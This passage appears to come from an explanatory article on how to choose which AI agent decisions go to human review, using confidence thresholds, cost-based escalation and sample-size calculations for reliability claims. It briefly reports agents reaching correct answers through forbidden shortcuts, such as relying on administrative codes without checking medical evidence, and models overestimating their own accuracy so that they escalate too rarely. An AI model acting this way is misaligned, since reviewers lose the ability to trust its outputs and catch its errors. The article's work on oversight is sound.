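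Three AI systems judged each case using detailed instructions from clinicians, and the majority verdict became the reference answer. Clinicians decided only the 11 cases in which all three disagreed. The researchers also tested two of these systems, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, among their 16 models, so the reference answers may have favoured those two.

In a sample of 70 cases with a majority answer, clinicians agreed with that answer 91% of the time. They agreed in all 46 cases where the three systems had given the same answer, but in only 18 of the 24 where one system had given a different answer. If the same pattern held for all 183 cases where one system differed, the reference answer would differ from a clinician's in about 46 of the 750 cases, or 6%. An agent that always agreed with the clinicians would then score about 94%.

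An agent can also reach the right answer in an unacceptable way, for example by relying on an administrative code without checking the medical evidence. About 22% of all runs included such a forbidden shortcut. When the researchers counted these runs as failures, Sonnet 5 needed review of 41.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 of 46.9%, so the cost difference between them fell to $2,650 per 1,000 cases. Under this definition, both agents are undeployable according to the paper's text but pass in its results table. An auditor would probably prefer this stricter definition.

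The mix of cases is also artificial. Chatrath and colleagues deliberately included many difficult and indeterminate cases, and they warn against treating the proportions as those of a real hospital. A hospital with more routine cases might need much less review. It should choose its threshold using a sample of its own cases rather than copying the study's.

### Other ways to choose cases for review

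The main rule used only stated confidence. For comparison, the researchers tried a rule that also sent every "indeterminate" answer to a person. It did slightly better, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. People reviewed an average of 48.9% of cases across all targets, compared with 53.0% under the main rule. Indeterminate answers were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for yes-or-no answers. At the 76% target, the second rule reduced Sonnet 5's review rate to 21.1% and GPT-5.4's to 31.2%, but it made GPT-5.6-Luna fail. A company should therefore look for simple features of a case that predict errors, such as the type of answer or an unusual currency on an invoice, and test them alongside confidence.

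Another option is to run the agent several times and review the cases where its answers differ. Chatrath and colleagues ran five agents three times each on 148 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same answer all three times in about 80% of cases, and those answers were right about 81% of the time, compared with 73% across all its runs. However, the company would have to pay for three runs, and nearly one in five of the answers it accepted without review would still be wrong.

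A company can also set the threshold from the cost of an error instead of a reliability target. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that, if reviewers are always right, it is cheapest to escalate whenever the agent's probability of being right is below

1 − cost of a review / cost of an error.

If a review costs $50 and an error costs $1,000, the confidence threshold for review is 95%. If reviewers are right only 90% of the time, a review prevents fewer losses, and the threshold drops to 0.90 − 0.05 = 85%. This method avoids an arbitrary target but requires well-calibrated confidence scores, while a rule based on past results only needs scores that separate correct outputs from errors well.

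Agents differ greatly in how cautious they are, which is a problem for the even simpler approach of letting the agent decide when to ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini tended to act alone once the likely accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano waited for about 91%. Without that information, the models acted as if they were more accurate than they were in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of decision. The researchers inferred this from how often the models escalated, not from any confidence they stated.

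Instructions can help an agent decide when to escalate. When GPT-5-mini was told the relative cost of an error and given more time to reason, its share of correct escalation decisions rose from 65% to 87%. These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may judge better. But a company can test, freeze and change a threshold in its own software without retraining the agent.

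### How many cases a high target needs

A target of 76% would be far too low for paying invoices or issuing refunds, and higher targets need more evidence. If a company tests n independent cases and finds no failures, it can claim a reliability of p with 95% confidence when

pⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes 299 test cases without a failure, because a system that was right exactly 99% of the time would have slightly less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Showing 95% reliability takes 59 cases, and 99.9% takes 2,995.

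Showing that the system is right at least 99% of the time takes 299 cases with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two. The company should decide on the number of cases beforehand, because adding cases until the result looks good makes the test too easy to pass. It should also plan for more than the minimum, because even a system that is right 99.5% of the time has only about a 22% chance of handling 299 cases without a failure.

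The cases must also differ from each other. Running ten invoices 30 times each gives 300 results but little information about other invoices, so *READY or Not* treats repeated runs of a case as one case. If many invoices come from the same supplier, their errors may be related, and the company needs to test more invoices.

These counts apply to final outcomes, including those of reviewed cases. If the company measures outcomes only for work it accepts without review, and it accepts 70% of cases that way, it needs about 427 cases to obtain 299 accepted ones. It would also have to show that its reviewers are right at least 99% of the time, unless the accepted work is accurate enough to offset a lower rate among reviewers.

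The reference answers also have to be more accurate than the target. If 6% of them are wrong, a perfect system would appear to fail about 18 of 299 cases. The medical cases are therefore accurate enough to test a 76% target, but no number of them could support a claim of 99%.

Even a large test can provide little information about rare disasters, because the reliability figure counts a trivial mistake and a ruinous one equally. The method lets a company add a limit on its worst losses, but the clinical test did not use one. With 375 cases, an estimate of the average loss in the worst 1% would depend on about four cases.

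### Independent evidence

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these results or a trial of the method with real reviewers. The results cover one kind of work and one random split of the cases, and they come from a company with a commercial interest in evaluation. Xue and colleagues call a passing rule "certified". They add that this holds only under the stated assumptions, but a buyer could easily miss the one about reviewers.

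The commercial interest does not make the calculations wrong, and the researchers published several results that were inconvenient for them, such as the success of the rule that reviewed every indeterminate answer. The lower bounds have a small flaw because they treat the share of reviewed cases as exactly known, although it would vary from sample to sample. A rough recalculation that allows for this variation gives almost the same bounds, so the flaw probably does not change which agents passed.

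Scale AI lists a second set of 5,074 cases for the method, taken from *PSEBench* (2026), in which a model decides whether Minnesota requires a hospital to report an incident. No review rates for this work seem to be public yet. The agent again only gives a judgement, so the results would not show how well the method works for agents that issue refunds or change databases, where review after the action may come too late.
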